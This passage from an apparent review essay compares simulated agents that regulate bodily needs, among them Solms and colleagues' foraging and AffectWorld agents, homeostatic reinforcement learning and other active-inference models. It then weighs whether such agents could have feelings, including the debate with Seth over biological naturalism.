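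The zombie stops returning because it has accurate information. An agent with poor sensors could be uncertain about its hunger and keep returning even if it felt nothing, so this example doesn't show that the behaviour depends on *felt* uncertainty. The faulty-sensor zombie raises a problem for the more drug-like version of the test, in which the body simulator sends a false reading. Both agents would then receive the same false information and would differ in how they handled it.

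A longer test might reveal that difference. The 2026 agent should eventually leave, once the evidence of its growing need outweighs the false signals, while the faulty-sensor zombie would stay until it died. Uncertainty mainly makes the 2026 agent look for information, so it should also spend more time doing this when its signals conflict. These results would help show whether the mechanism works as its designers describe, but not whether the agent feels anything.

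Solms and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the test's limits and say that the mechanism matters more than the behaviour. They would accept a simpler situation, in which someone pushes the agent away from its preferred state and it must infer the condition of its body. They argue that if the mechanism is right, the agent should feel good whenever it can take an action that it infers will bring it closer to that state.

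### Experiments with inferred needs

The team has published results from simpler agents that infer their needs. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, the agents live in a version of AffectWorld where hunger, thirst and lack of air can each kill them. Hunger and thirst each have eleven levels, but the agent senses them on a six-point scale. If it spreads its sensing evenly, each reading is right 65% of the time. Concentrating on one need raises that to 90% for that need and lowers it to 52.5% for the others.

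Agents that spread their sensing evenly survived for 56% of a 120-step trial on average. Agents that concentrated their sensing on the need they believed to be most urgent survived for 83%. A third group sensed evenly but wanted food or water more as the corresponding need grew. It survived for 67% of the trial, an improvement over the first group that could be due to chance. Agents with both changes survived for 94%.

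Uncertainty about the body seems to have caused few problems here. The researchers also let agents set their preferences from the true levels of their needs instead of their beliefs about those levels, and survival didn't change on any of the eleven original layouts. This is probably because the designers had built in a model of how the agents' bodies change from step to step. A noisy reading only had to correct a prediction that was already good, but at the failed spring the prediction is wrong.

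On six layouts, the researchers kept all the bodily signals equally reliable but made the agent treat the most urgent one as more reliable than it was. Survival still rose by 33 percentage points, so better knowledge of the body may not be the main benefit of concentrating on one need.

These agents lack some of what Solms and colleagues describe. They choose the most urgent need by a fixed rule based only on how depleted each need seems, ignoring opportunities. How strongly a plan's score affects the agent's choice is also fixed. In the earlier experiments for *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, the team switched off the part of the score that rewards information about hidden states, so uncertainty couldn't make those agents look for information as the case study describes.

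Those agents' beliefs about their bodies also stayed close to the truth. The team acknowledges that it didn't test what happens when such beliefs are badly wrong. The place preference test is meant to create that situation.

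## Other simulated agents that regulate a body

Researchers built simulated agents that regulate a body well before the Cape Town group did, usually to explain hunger, stress or learning in animals. Their designs have much in common with the group's. Several have competing needs, and one treats good and bad affect as changes in confidence, much as Solms now does. In some, the agent has to infer the state of its body, whereas the foraging agent reads its body's state directly. Very few of the designers suggest that their agents might feel anything.

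### Reflexes, anticipation and plans

The neuroscientist Anil Seth worked with Alec Tschantz, Giovanni Pezzulo and three others on *Simulating homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed forms of interoceptive control using active inference* (2022). They start from the idea that an agent controls its body by reducing the gap between the bodily sensations it expects and the ones it gets. Their simulations show that reflexes, anticipation and planning can all regulate the body this way, but each needs a different generative model.

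Suppose strong sun warms an animal by 0.1 °C a minute. Its set point is 37 °C, and each minute a reflex such as sweating removes a tenth of any excess above that. With the reflex alone, the animal's temperature settles at 38 °C, where sweating removes heat as fast as the sun adds it. An animal that can predict the sun could lower its set point to 36.5 °C beforehand and settle at 37.5 °C instead, but if the sun never came out, it would end up half a degree too cold. An animal that can plan could avoid the sun's heat by walking into the shade, but it would need to know where the shade is and what walking there would do.

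*Allostatic Self-efficacy*, an active inference account of fatigue and depression, describes this temporary shift of a set point as an efficient way for higher-level predictions to control a reflex.

The foraging agent responds to its needs only by planning. It can't sweat, so it responds to every need by moving on the grid, and it anticipates needs by looking several steps ahead. The 2026 agent adds stereotyped routines for the needs it isn't attending to. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) had already combined reflex-like, habitual and goal-directed behaviour in one scheme, where precision helps to regulate habits and plans.

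### A stress hormone that moves the set point

*Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (Khan and Lowe, 2024) describes a simulated agent whose set point shifts as it runs into trouble. The agent has two needs, energy and "socialness", each on a scale from 0 to 1 with a set point of 0.7. Both fall by 0.03 at every step, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. It can eat, play or explore. Eating and playing each raise the matching need by 0.4, but only if food or a friend is present, which happens by chance on a fifth of steps. Exploring guarantees that both are present on the next step.

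The agent can't read its energy level. It gets a "tummy rumble" when its energy is below the set point and a loneliness signal when its socialness is below the set point. From these signals, and from any food or friend it observes, it infers whether it is hungry, playful or satisfied. These are three values of one hidden state, so an agent that is both starving and lonely can only divide its belief between hungry and playful. This model doesn't keep the needs distinct, as Solms and colleagues want their agent's model to do.

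The program releases simulated cortisol, a stress hormone, when observations become more surprising or when no action stands out as the best. Cortisol moves the set point for energy, and in one version it also slows learning. Khan and Lowe compared four versions over ten runs of 300 steps each. The agent with neither learning nor cortisol effects stayed alive for 41% of the time on average. Learning alone raised this to 68%, a moving set point alone to 89%, and both together to 96%. With so few runs, chance could explain the gap between 89% and 96%, but the moving set point clearly helped.

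Cortisol probably helped by warning the agent earlier that its energy was low. The basic agent spent 87% of its steps trying to play and ate only when it was very sure that it was hungry. In the version with cortisol but no learning, the set point rose to 0.81 on average. With that set point, an agent that starts with full energy gets its first rumble after 7 steps instead of 11, with about 26 steps of energy left instead of 22. None of the four versions has a set point fixed at 0.8, so the results don't show whether the agent needed a hormone that responds to stress or just a higher threshold. The published formula also seems to contain a mistake. It divides the set point by one plus the rise in cortisol, which would lower the set point under stress, but Khan and Lowe say stress raises it.

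Cortisol gives this agent's uncertainty a direct effect on its body. The program calculates how undecided the agent is and uses the result to change the agent's set point and learning, whereas uncertainty in the 2026 agent mainly drives the search for information. Neither agent observes its own uncertainty, and the cortisol agent doesn't observe its cortisol either, so it doesn't sense its own stress. Khan and Lowe plot changes in surprise as "affective valence", but they call their agent disembodied and its labels illustrative, and they don't claim that it feels stressed.

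### Reward as the relief of a need

Homeostatic reinforcement learning derives an agent's reward from the state of its body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, laid the foundations. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains, they represent the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable. The drive $D$ is the distance from that point to the set point, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

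$$r_{t+1}=\beta\,(D_t-D_{t+1})$$

where $\beta$ only sets the scale.

Suppose an agent is 8 units short of water and 6 units short of food. If its drive is measured as straight-line distance, the drive is $\sqrt{8^2+6^2}=10$. Drinking two units lowers the drive to about 8.5 and earns a reward of 1.5, while eating two units lowers it to about 8.9 and earns 1.1. The agent therefore has more reason to drink, although it has no rule to serve the larger need first.

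This bears on Solms's argument that an agent with one total for all its needs could sleep its way out of thirst. If the agent is 8 units short of both water and sleep, its drive is about 11.3. Sleeping can lower that to 8, but only water can remove the rest. An agent with a single total can therefore still have to meet each need separately, provided the designer calculates the total from separate deficits.

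Combining needs into a single distance can still give a misleading measure of danger. Suppose a deficit of 10 in either need is fatal. An agent with deficits of 9 and 0 has a drive of 9, while one with deficits of 7 and 7 has a drive of about 9.9, so the agent closer to death is rated as better off. Using cubes and a cube root instead of squares and a square root would reverse the order. The foraging agent handles such cases with separate survival limits and a large penalty.

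Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking these rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable. The reason lies in discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. If each step's delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$, a number below 1, and we set $\beta$ to 1, the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so the agent can increase the total only by keeping its later drives low, and low drives count more the sooner they come. An agent that goes hungry to enjoy a bigger meal loses more than it gains. The foraging agent's points give it almost no such incentive to eat early.

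If dying simply ends the rewards, the same sum is equal for an agent that dies with a drive of 9 and one that lives forever with a drive of 9. The agent avoids death only because its drive tends to be high just before death. A designer who wants death to count for more has to add a penalty, as Hodson and colleagues did.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) simulates agents that can share food. Its simplest world has two agents, each with high or low energy. One can eat food or pass it to the other, which can't get food any other way. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps, that agent dies and the episode ends for both. The agent with the food has target probabilities of 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low energy, and its drive at each level is the negative logarithm of that level's probability. Active inference agents minimize the same quantity,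 called surprise, so both approaches can use the same formula for a need.

An agent whose drive depended only on its own energy rarely passed food to its partner, and learning to read the partner's energy level made no difference. It began to share when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own, which in effect made the partner's need a second need of its own. When both agents are low on energy, eating lowers the combined drive by 2.9 and passing the food lowers it by 1.5, so an agent that can see both levels does best to eat first and then share. Agents that had the added drive but could not see the partner's energy passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it.

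Yoshida and Man also want their agents to be vulnerable, meaning that a failing body makes it harder for the agent to look after itself. In their two-dimensional world, an agent that runs too low on energy can't move, and it recovers only if its partner feeds it. The foraging agent isn't vulnerable, because it walks and plans just as well when it is one step from starvation as when it has just eaten. Yoshida and Man write freely about empathy and emotion, but their experiments measure how long agents survive and how often they share.

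*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review of models in this tradition, mentions a design with a separate sub-agent for each need. Each sub-agent learns to meet its own need, and they compete only when it is time to act. The foraging agent's needs, by contrast, share one planner and one total score.

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023) turn these ideas into a general proposal in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, but don't simulate an agent. They ask designers to give internal states their own dynamics, let the outside world affect those states only in selected ways, and derive the primary reward from them. A robot might then tolerate a larger energy shortage where energy is plentiful than where it is scarce. An agent can still have exact access to its body's state when the body is separated from the world in this way. The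 foraging agent's timers, for example, are separate from the grid, and its planner reads them exactly.

### Hunger and curiosity

The foraging agent's preference precision is a fixed setting that determines how much the agent values information, regardless of how hungry it is. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes an active inference agent with a similar setting and one need, energy. Raising the setting makes the agent more conservative, so it explores less. At any setting, though, its choices vary most when it is well fed and vary less as its energy runs down.

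The comparison agent in that work has no preferred energy level. It tries to keep as many actions and situations as possible open, and it avoids starving because a dead agent has no options left. It explored widely while its energy was above about 15 and headed for food below that. Two different designs therefore produced agents that seem to grow single-minded when hungry, and neither agent needed to adjust an estimate of its own confidence.

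*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes that predictions about the body should change how much an agent values information. A starving agent could then ignore a chance to learn something that would interest it after a meal. In Solms's theory, too, the state of an agent's needs should affect what it attends to, but the foraging agent has no such link.

### Where valence comes from

The closest forerunner of Solms's recent account has no body to keep alive. In *Deeply Felt Affect* (2021), Casper Hesp, Ryan Smith and colleagues, including Friston, base valence on an agent's confidence in its own action model, the part of its model that rates possible plans. Confidence rises when new evidence favours the plans the agent already rated highly, and falls when the evidence favours others. In simplified form, the signal is

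$$(\pi-\pi_0)\cdot(-G)$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities of the plans before and after the new evidence, and $G$ is their expected free energy.

In the earlier example, two plans had expected free energies of 2 and 3 and probabilities of 73% and 27%. If an observation raises the first plan's probability to 90%, the signal is +0.17, and if it lowers that probability to 50%, the signal is −0.23. Hesp and colleagues call this signal affective charge. They tested the idea with a simulated rat that learns its way around a T-shaped maze before the experimenters reverse the situation it has learned.

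The 2021 agent, a simulated rat, also treats its valence as a hidden state that it has to infer, and uses the result to set its confidence in advance. The 2026 agent's confidence changes in response to new observations, not because the agent represents its uncertainty. In this respect the rat comes closer to registering how well it is doing, although it has no hunger or thirst that grows with time.

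*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) reviews some other active inference models, which define valence differently. In one proposal, valence is the rate at which free energy changes. In another, valence is how much better an outcome is than the agent expected, and arousal is the spread of the agent's beliefs.

These definitions can give different valences for the same event. Suppose a thirsty agent plans to visit a distant spring but is only half sure that the spring holds water. From a hill, it sees that the spring is full. Its confidence in its plan rises, so its valence is positive on Hesp's account. Its thirst is still growing, so the reward from drive reduction is slightly negative, although a learning agent's forecast of future reward would improve. When the agent drinks, drive reduction gives a large reward. If valence means doing better than expected, the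 drink produces almost none, because the agent was already sure of getting it. Running the simulation can't show which of these is the agent's real valence, because the designer chose the definition behind each number.

Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, tries to take some of that choice away from the designer. Balduzzi starts from a system's Jacobian, a table of how much each of its actions would change if its inputs or internal settings changed slightly. The overall size of this table measures how responsive the system is, and a dead system has a size of zero. Valence is the rate at which the logarithm of this size changes, counting only changes that come through the system's internal signals:

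$$v=\Big\langle \frac{\partial\lambda}{\partial u},\frac{du}{dt}\Big\rangle,\qquad \lambda=\log\lVert J\rVert$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian and $u$ stands for signals such as pain receptors, hunger signals and forecasts.

Because of the logarithm, a loss of the same size lowers $\lambda$ more when the system is nearer death. If hunger signals cut all of a body's responses from 100% of full strength to 90%, $\lambda$ falls by 0.11. A cut from 20% to 10% lowers it by 0.69, more than six times as much. $\lambda$ includes only internal signals because people don't feel every kind of damage. Brain tissue has no pain receptors, for instance, so a stroke can destroy part of the cortex painlessly.

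Balduzzi tested the definition on a small model of a body with an energy reserve, tissue and receptors. When the signal from the reserve was blocked, the formula gave no negative valence for the reserve's depletion, so the depletion counted as unfelt. Driving the same signal produced "hunger" even with the reserve intact. This resembles the misleading signals in Solms's place preference test, but Balduzzi's agent can be misled without a generative model. When the model body learned how strongly to respond to its receptors, injuries came to "hurt" in proportion to the harm they did. When the energy reserve could also influence that response, the body learned to suppress pain as its energy ran low. It learned to put one need ahead of another, whereas the Cape Town group wrote the rule for ranking needs in its AffectWorld agents by hand.

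In one version, Balduzzi let the body learn to maximise its own responsiveness, and it became a "wirehead", a system that stimulates its own good signals instead of looking after itself.

### The agents side by side

The table includes the two AffectWorld studies from Cape Town alongside the three main systems.

| Agent | What it regulates | What it knows of its body | What puts one need first | Affect and claims about feeling |
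|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging agent (Hodson and colleagues) | Food, water, sleep | Exact levels | Total score of each plan | No account of affect, no claim |
| 2026 agent (Solms and colleagues) | Three needs | Limited signals | Inferred effect on confidence of surviving | Changing confidence; it may plausibly feel |
| Hydar (Timmer) | Food, temperature | A reading for each need | Precision | Changes in precision; a proof of concept |
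| AffectWorld agents (August and October 2026) | Hunger, thirst, air | Noisy signals | Sharper sensing or stronger preferences for urgent needs | No claim |
| Three forms of control (Tschantz and colleagues) | Bodily variables such as temperature | Sensations compared with expectations | Not the main question | A model of control and its disorders |
| Cortisol agent (Khan and Lowe) | Energy, socialness | On/off signals | Belief about its motivation, with energy preferred | Stress hormone and changes in surprise; no claim |
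| Maze rat (Hesp and colleagues) | No growing bodily need | – | – | Inferred confidence in its action model |
| Homeostatic reinforcement learning (Keramati and Gutkin) | One or more bodily variables | Deficits that set the reward | Largest fall in total drive | Reward as relief |
| Food-sharing agents (Yoshida and Man) | Energy | Exact level | Own hunger counts double the partner's | Language of empathy, tests of behaviour |
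| Model body (Balduzzi) | Energy, tissue | Signals that can fail | Learned strength of response | Signalled change in responsiveness; conditions for feeling |

### What is new in the Cape Town designs

Most of the individual features in the Cape Town designs have precedents. Homeostatic reinforcement learning can handle any number of needs, the cortisol agent has to infer its motivation from crude signals, and Hesp and colleagues' model linked valence to confidence in plans. Smith worked on both that model and the foraging agent, so the overlap is not surprising.

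The new part of the foraging agent is its learning algorithm, which improves an imagined map during planning. The algorithm helps the agent find food in an unfamiliar world, but it would work just as well for finding things unrelated to bodily needs, such as keys.

The group's clearest contribution to bodily regulation is AffectWorld's limited budget of sensory precision. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* points out that earlier models used precision to regulate the body, or to direct attention to something outside it, but hadn't moved a fixed budget between competing needs. Agents that sensed their most urgent need most sharply survived 41% of trials, compared with 20% for agents that sensed all their needs equally well. Agents that sensed their least urgent need most sharply did worse than either. About half of the benefit disappeared when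 the researchers let the sharper signal inform the agent's beliefs but not its planning.

Making food more attractive to a hungry agent is the more familiar approach, since homeostatic reinforcement learning does something similar through reward. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* tested both methods on 72 further layouts. Stronger preferences for whatever the agent lacked increased survival by 8 percentage points on average, and the two methods together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The preferences made no clear difference on the hardest layouts, where the team had expected them to help most. The team also warns that different mechanisms can produce the same survival, so behaviour alone can't show which one an agent uses. By the same reasoning, a good survival record can't show that an agent works the way Solms says feeling works.

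Of the agents in the table, only the 2026 agent would combine several competing needs, a body whose state is hidden from it, priorities that depend on opportunities, and confidence that changes as a plan unfolds. This combination may matter because an agent that is confident about the wrong need could behave quite differently from one that always has accurate information about its needs.

Solms and colleagues interpret their agent in a more distinctive way. They write that when it makes a wrong inference about its needs it moves towards its own oblivion, "which is registered in the form of distressing feelings". Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), who include Friston, Seth and Smith, are more reserved. In *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, they look for what active inference models of conscious phenomena have in common, and describe their approach as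 "not so much about the emergence of consciousness". The Cape Town group's own AffectWorld papers are just as reserved, although Solms is a senior author of both. They offer their biological readings as hypotheses and don't say that the agents feel hungry.

Balduzzi comes closest to sharing Solms's ambition, with a hypothesis about which systems could have valence. It excludes language models because they don't act to keep themselves going. It might also exclude the foraging agent. For Balduzzi, a need is at stake only if neglecting it reduces the system's ability to respond, but the foraging agent's hunger changes what it looks for and doesn't weaken any of its responses before the trial ends.

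## What the simulations can and cannot show about feeling

Solms's project depends on three claims: that engineers can build the mechanism he describes, that it helps an agent cope with competing needs, and that an agent with it feels. The simulations provide strong evidence for the first claim and some evidence for the second. Survival scores cannot settle the third, which depends on a philosophical argument.

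### Whether anyone has built the mechanism

The table compares the theory's requirements with what each system contains. The AffectWorld column describes the October 2026 experiments, which have come closest.

| Requirement | Foraging agent | Hydar | AffectWorld agents | 2026 agent, as described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several needs | Three, all lethal | Two, neither lethal | Three, all lethal | Three |
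| Need levels the agent must infer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A world that changes unpredictably | Yes | Only through sensor noise | No | Yes |
| Precision that adjusts itself | No | Yes, by the 2018 equation | Moves by a hand-written rule | Confidence in plans |
| Priorities that respond to opportunities | Through plan scores | No | Through plan scores | Yes |
| Published results | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

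The agents in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* had three needs, any of which could kill them if unmet. They had to infer the state of their bodies, and they shifted their most precise sensing among all three needs according to what they believed. The simulation combined most of what the theory requires in a single program.

The remaining gap concerns precision, which in these experiments is the probability that a bodily reading is correct. The designers fixed a high value and a low one, and the agent's beliefs determine only which need gets the high value. In Solms's theory, a system works out its confidence from how its predictions turn out. The AffectWorld agents learn from experience which readings go with which need levels, so in effect they slowly estimate how reliable their senses are, but the rule that directs their sensing doesn't use that estimate. Hydar infers precision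 from its errors, but it can't die from unmet needs. So no published run has used the kind of precision the theory describes in an agent that has several lethal needs and can't observe its body directly.

How much this matters depends on what "adjusting confidence" means. According to Solms and colleagues, the 2026 agent's confidence in a plan changes because new observations change its beliefs. The AffectWorld agents already do this, because a disappointing observation makes them less likely to keep the old plan. If that counts as adjusting confidence, they have nearly everything in the table except a changing world, yet the team doesn't suggest that they feel anything. If it doesn't count, Solms and colleagues need to specify what else the agent must do, which they don't do in the case study.

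None of the missing parts looks hard to program, so the mechanism can probably be built once its designers decide exactly what it is. Someone could run Hydar's equation on AffectWorld's three needs, although it might work badly there because it gives little weight to a need that stays unmet.

### Whether it helps with competing needs

The foraging agent's survival times are almost no evidence about affect. Every algorithm that Hodson and colleagues tested had the same three needs, with the same timers and limits, and some survived longer mainly because they were better at seeking information. The program has no affect component that an experimenter could switch off.

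*ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, 2026) draws on a hypothesis of Nicholas Humphrey's and compares three versions of one agent. The first is a basic version, the second adds a loop that makes sensory signals persist, and the third keeps the loop and adds a stand-in for affect that outputs valence and arousal. Because each version adds one part to the last, an experimenter can trace a change in behaviour to that part.

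The AffectWorld experiments are the nearest equivalent from Cape Town. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, the agents had the same needs, planner and total precision, and differed only in how they divided that precision among their needs. Those that gave the largest share to their most urgent need survived about twice as often as those that spread it evenly. The better agents survived 41% of trials, a fair result on a task where even a planner that the researchers supplied with the true model of the environment survived only about 66%.

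The sharper signal can affect an agent's beliefs about its body, its planning, or both, and it seems to have helped these agents mainly through planning. On five easy layouts, agents that used it only for planning survived 87% of trials, compared with 70% for the complete design. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that sharper beliefs helped. When the team made the agents' models slow to change and withheld the sharper signal from the planner, survival fell from 91% to 2%.

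The published formulas suggest why planning matters so much. The planner predicts which bodily readings a plan will bring and scores the plan by how strongly the agent prefers them. Suppose a reading is correct with probability $\kappa$ and is otherwise equally likely to show any of the five wrong levels. The true level of a need then affects the score in proportion to

$$w=\kappa-\frac{1-\kappa}{5}$$

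For the need the agent attends to, $\kappa$ is 0.9 and $w$ is 0.88. For the others, $\kappa$ is about 0.57 and $w$ is 0.48. The planner therefore gives the attended need about 1.8 times as much weight as each of the others, though the real ratio will vary because the agents learn their sensing model as they go. The score in these experiments gave no credit for information about hidden states, so sharper sensing had exactly the same effect in the planner as a stronger preference. A thermostat-like controller could get the same effect by multiplying its most urgent need by about 1.8.

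The October experiments compared sharper sensing with stronger preferences, but the preferences were for food and water, and no resource matched the lack of air. The team says a fair comparison would need either preferences over bodily states or an action that restores air. Until someone runs one, the AffectWorld results support giving priority to urgent needs, but they don't show that an agent has to do this by adjusting precision, let alone by feeling.

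### The experiments that are missing

A better test would put every variant into one environment, for example AffectWorld's bodies on the seasonal grid, with the same planner throughout.

Experiments should compare agents that add their needs together with agents that keep them separate. The crudest test would use an agent that models only its total need, though its body can still die of thirst. That agent would presumably rest when it should drink, as Solms's example predicts, so we would learn little from it. A more informative test would compare an agent that tracks its needs separately but adds them up when scoring plans, as the foraging agent does, with one that first picks a need and then plans for it, as Solms and colleagues say the 2026 agent does.

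The agents should also differ in how they set precision. The Cape Town team has compared even sensing with a hand-written rule. Timmer let Hydar infer precision but did not report a fixed-precision version for comparison. An agent that infers precision from its errors should be tested against one that senses evenly and one that follows a hand-written rule. Given the problem with the 2018 equation, it might do worse than the agent that senses evenly.

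The simulations should also compare agents that know the state of their bodies exactly with agents that have to infer it. The team has made two partial checks, each of which gave exact knowledge to only part of the agent. In October it let the agents' food and water preferences depend on their true need levels, which made no difference to survival. In August it ran a small pilot, with one layout and three random seeds, in which the true levels decided where the agent directed its sensing.

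The full experiment needs twelve agents to cover two ways of handling needs, three ways of setting precision, and a body that is either known or hidden, and the interesting results would be in how these factors interact. An agent that knows its body exactly should survive at least as well as one that has to guess, so that comparison alone can't test the theory. But if adjusting confidence is a way of coping with uncertainty, it should help most when the body is hidden. For example, if inferred precision raised survival from 80% to 82% with a known body and from 50% to 75% with a hidden one, that would fit Solms's account of what the adjustment is for. An equal gain in both cases would suggest that it serves some other purpose.

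Experimenters would also need to measure more than survival. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, stronger preferences kept the agent's most endangered need further from its limit, by about 5% of that need's range. Sharper sensing made no clear difference to this distance on the original layouts, but it made the agent's beliefs about its body more certain. Agents with stronger preferences also encountered a narrower range of need levels, so they learned less about levels outside it. Measurements like these can distinguish two mechanisms that keep an agent alive equally long, and in an animal they might show which of the two it uses.

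Solms's theory says that feeling evolved for dealing with unfamiliar situations. That claim would be harder to defend if agents with the complete mechanism did no better in such situations than simpler agents. If they did do better, it would still be unclear whether they felt anything, since the mechanism might work without feeling.

### From mechanism to feeling

Since Solms and colleagues accept that behaviour can't decide the matter, their case rests on how the agent works:

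1. Affect is good or bad *for* someone. Running out of oxygen is bad for the animal in the burning building, but it isn't bad for the universe.
2. An animal with several needs must be able to tell them apart, so its affects differ in kind.
3. It can't attend to everything, so it feels only the needs that currently have priority.
4. It has no direct access to its body. It must infer its needs from behind a Markov blanket, and these inferences belong to its own point of view.
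5. A state with all of these features simply is a feeling, so there must be something it is like to be a system that has such states.

This is why they want the agent's body to be hidden from it. They argue that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself and the world would just see events unfolding, with no place for subjectivity. By that standard, the foraging agent could have a point of view on the season and the map, but not on its own hunger.

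The difficulty is in the last step. Solms and colleagues say they use words like "subjective" in a deflationary sense, which applies quite widely. A Mars rover, for example, might have to keep its battery charged and its electronics warm, estimate both from imperfect sensors, and sometimes choose between them. A flat battery would be bad for the rover but not for its surroundings. Either this rover has feelings, or the list leaves out something that feeling requires. Solms could answer that the rover doesn't adjust its confidence as it explores unfamiliar situations. But a programmer could add that too, and it isn't obvious why this would turn an estimate of battery charge into a feeling.

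The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in 1995 that explaining a cognitive function never automatically explains experience. This objection applies to the 2026 agent, because everything it does can be described as updating probabilities, scoring plans and moving. Solms and colleagues reply that Chalmers was talking about cognition. They say vision might occur without inner experience, but they doubt that feeling could. They also point out that one person could see red where another sees green without either behaving differently, whereas someone who felt pain as pleasure would soon make fatal choices.

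The dispute is about whether the agent's changing confidence is a feeling or only serves the function that feelings serve in animals. A definition can't settle this, even though an unfelt feeling is certainly a contradiction in terms. Solms and colleagues accept that some affective functions may not involve consciousness. They also concede in a footnote that the example of pleasure and pain limits what an affect could be like only if the affect is conscious.

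Their stronger reply is that the objection applies to brains as well. A scientist who traced every nerve impulse in a thirsty person would find a mechanism and no feeling, because only the person can experience the thirst. This seems right, so a complete mechanical description of the agent doesn't prove that it feels nothing, though it isn't evidence of feeling either. For other people and animals, we have further reasons to infer feeling, such as shared ancestry, similar brains and, in people, what they say. The agent shares no ancestry with us and has no brain like ours, and its designers gave it no way to report anything.

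Nor does active inference fill the gap, since it is not a theory of consciousness in itself, as Whyte and colleagues point out.

The team plans to have other researchers accept its tests in advance. This won't be easy, because a test that follows from Solms's theory may persuade only the people who already accept that theory. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and an analysis in which only 7% of experiments tested more than one theory.

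### Whether anything is at stake

Another objection is that nothing real depends on whether a simulated need is met. When the foraging agent dies, the computer is unharmed, and the agent starts the next trial with everything it has learned.

Solms and colleagues think their agent has something to lose because, unlike a language model, it can cease to exist as a result of its own mistakes. They also argue that it has its own goals. They consider it unreasonable to discount those goals because designers wrote them, since evolution programmed people too.

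Unlike a language model, the agent has a future that depends on what it does. Whether that makes the stakes real depends on whether a simulated death is a kind of death or only a representation of one. Seth gives the most developed reasons for thinking it is only a representation in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*.

Seth points out that simulating a thing doesn't usually produce it: "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." But a computer that simulates playing chess does play chess. So a simulation of the processes behind consciousness is guaranteed to be conscious only if consciousness is a kind of computation. Seth argues that saying the rain would feel wet to an agent inside the simulation assumes that computation is enough for experience, which is the point in question. Solms and colleagues make the same assumption when they compare their agent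 to the brain, and they state that the comparison holds "under functionalist assumptions".

Seth doubts the assumption because brains don't separate neatly into software and hardware. Some nerve impulses seem to protect the cell by preventing a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so the signalling is linked to the cell's metabolism. Nitric oxide carries signals by spreading freely through cell membranes, and a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Timing also matters in a brain, whereas in standard computation only the order of the steps counts. Pausing the 2026 agent for a week halfway through a bout of thirst would not change what the program did next.

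Seth's positive case starts from two ideas that Solms shares: the brain predicts the state of the body in order to keep it alive, and emotional experience is good or bad because it serves that regulation. But for Seth, regulation extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild their own parts and boundaries (autopoiesis). On this view, living things have something at stake at every level, and a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though not necessarily made of carbon. He calls this position biological naturalism and says his case for it "is not watertight".

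### How Solms and colleagues read Seth

Solms and colleagues present Seth as conceding much of what their argument needs. They say he grounds affective consciousness in active inference, cybernetics, autopoiesis and the free energy principle, and they add that none of these depends on a particular material. They also quote him as allowing that physical robots could have real, non-biological forms of homeostasis and allostasis. They say he accepts that such robots would be "artificially alive" and have "real artificial consciousness".

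The accepted manuscript of Seth's article doesn't support this reading. The phrase about active inference describes the basis of his argument for biological naturalism, so it is part of his case against machines like theirs. He also thinks that prediction in living systems probably depends on their material, and he calls computer versions of it "pale shadows" of the real process.

The sentence about robots shows how a body might matter if consciousness depends on what a system is made of. Seth adds that these robots would lack autopoiesis, and he doesn't call them alive or conscious. He thinks consciousness requires life, but says there can be life without consciousness. Solms and colleagues cite work by Friston as proof that autopoiesis can be engineered too. If engineering it means simulating it, Seth's objection applies again, because a simulated cell doesn't make actual parts.

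The example concerns physical robots, but the Cape Town agent is virtual. Seth says that if computation is sufficient for consciousness, a virtual body in a virtual world should be enough, but he doubts that computation is sufficient. Putting the architecture into a robot, as Solms intends, would give it a physical battery that runs down and physical parts that break. That would partly address the worry about stakes, but the robot still wouldn't rebuild itself.

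So Solms and colleagues can't count Seth as a partial ally, but they don't have to accept his conclusion either. Seth reports that the journal has published 50 commentaries on the article, and several resist it:

- Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems.
- Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, a blog post written in response to the article, sees no reason why consciousness should need autopoiesis and describes an AI system that would have a minimal form of it.
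- *Steam-engine naturalism* objects to using predictive processing and the free energy principle to rule out artificial consciousness.
- Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks that Seth's ambitious use of predictive processing is probably a wrong turn.

Godfrey-Smith's criticism could be a bigger problem for Solms than for Seth. Seth could stop emphasizing prediction and still tie consciousness to life, but Solms's agent is built entirely out of predictions.

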